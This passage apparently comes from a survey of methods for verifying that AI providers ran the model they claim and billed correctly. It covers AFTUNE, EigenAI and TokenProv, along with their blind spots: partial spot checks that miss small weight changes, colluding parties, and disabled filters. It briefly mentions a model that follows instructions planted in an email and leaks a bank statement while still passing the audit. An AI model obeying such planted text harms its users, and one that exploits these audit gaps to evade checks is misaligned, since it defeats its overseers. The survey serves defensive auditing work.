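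A provider can save even more time by proving less of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and later reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove a whole run of Llama-2-7B. But checking one path can miss an error elsewhere, and the provider has to reveal some of its weights.

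### Checking one block at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE, which uses trusted hardware for spot checks inside a single answer. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. While the model runs on ordinary processors, the provider records the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks a block, and a trusted execution environment recomputes it from the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. The secure hardware therefore needs enough memory for only one block, and the customer never sees the weights.

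As in IMMACULATE, the customer chooses which blocks to check after the provider has committed. If the provider replaced the whole model, checking any one block should expose it. But a change to 10% of the parameters could fit in one block of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four. A customer who checked half the blocks would then find that change only half the time.

AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a model further on the customer's data. Recording the values made fine-tuning take 11–36% longer for the two language models tested. For answers, AFTUNE recommends at least 32-bit precision, because at 16 bits rounding errors were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the result. IMMACULATE can work with 16-bit answers because it looks for large differences across many tokens. However, it was designed to catch cheaper models,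 not an attacker who carefully adjusts a few values.

### Running the request again

EigenAI makes honest runs produce identical results. Everyone uses the same type of processor and the same software, which adds numbers in a fixed order and makes its random choices from a recorded seed. In 10,000 runs on H100 processors, every result matched. Its matrix multiplication software ran at 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard version.

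Under EigenAI's rules, the company running the model puts up a deposit and publishes each request and answer in encrypted form, with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge an answer for a limited time. If someone does, a committee repeats the computation in trusted execution environments, and the company loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds of the committee get exactly the same answer.

If cheating gains the company $G$ per answer, the deposit is $S$, and the chance of a challenge is $\pi$, cheating loses money on average when

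$$(1 - \pi)\,G < \pi S.$$

Suppose the company saves one cent on each false answer and would lose $1,000 if caught. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of a challenge exceeds about one in 100,000. So a deposit can make even rare checks a strong deterrent, as long as the committee is honest.

With exact matching, an honest company can also be punished for a hardware fault. Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory changed some results until they switched on error correction. The committee needs the model's weights to repeat the computation, so this approach is much easier to use with open-weight models. The evidence for the system comes from the company that built it.

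### Checking the bill

Proving that each answer came from the right model doesn't guarantee a correct bill. Suppose an agent makes two calls through a gateway, one costing five cents and the other two. The gateway could list the five-cent receipt twice and leave out the two-cent receipt, charging ten cents instead of seven. Each listed receipt would be genuine, and the total would match the list.

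*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, which prevents this by matching calls to receipts. When the gateway passes a call to the provider, both sign a record of it. The auditor requires the bill to contain exactly one receipt for each record. Either company can give her its copy of the records, so the gateway can't hide a call if the provider reports it. She then recalculates the total from the verified charges. Kamimura's rule that every attempt must have exactly one outcome works in much the same way.

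In a simulation, an attacker could sign false records and adjust after each rejection. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler system that checked only individual signatures accepted the first attempt in all 100 trials. Another system matched the signed records but lacked TokenProv's proofs of what the provider did. It also rejected all 1,600 attempts, so the matching was enough to stop these attacks.

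A service running TokenProv processed requests at 94–107% of its speed without it. The cryptographic proofs tested took only about 148 milliseconds per call because they covered the billing arithmetic and not the model's computation. The full design also requires a proof or attestation of the model's run, but the experiments don't show how much overhead that would add.

TokenProv also can't find a call if everyone who knows about it hides it. The auditor accepted all 500 test cases in which the agent's software and the gateway hid calls together, and all 500 in which the provider joined them and all three submitted consistent records. A correct bill can still include calls that the customer didn't need.

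### The right model can still give a harmful answer

None of these methods checks whether an answer is safe. If the genuine model follows the instructions in the stranger's email and sends the bank statement, its logits still match the reference model's, so the answer passes IMMACULATE's audit, and the bill could also show the correct number of tokens.

The audit also wouldn't reveal that a provider had switched off its filter, because the filter is a separate program that the hash of the main model doesn't cover. Anthropic's probe reads the main model's activations but has its own weights, and a proof that the main model ran doesn't show that the probe ran too.

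A filter that is itself a language model could have its own audit. For example, an outside service ran Llama Guard for the proof-of-guardrail prototype. That service could publish a hash of the filter model and commit to its logits, and an auditor could then check a sample of the filter's verdicts. A passed check would be good evidence that the genuine Llama Guard produced those verdicts, but not that they were correct.
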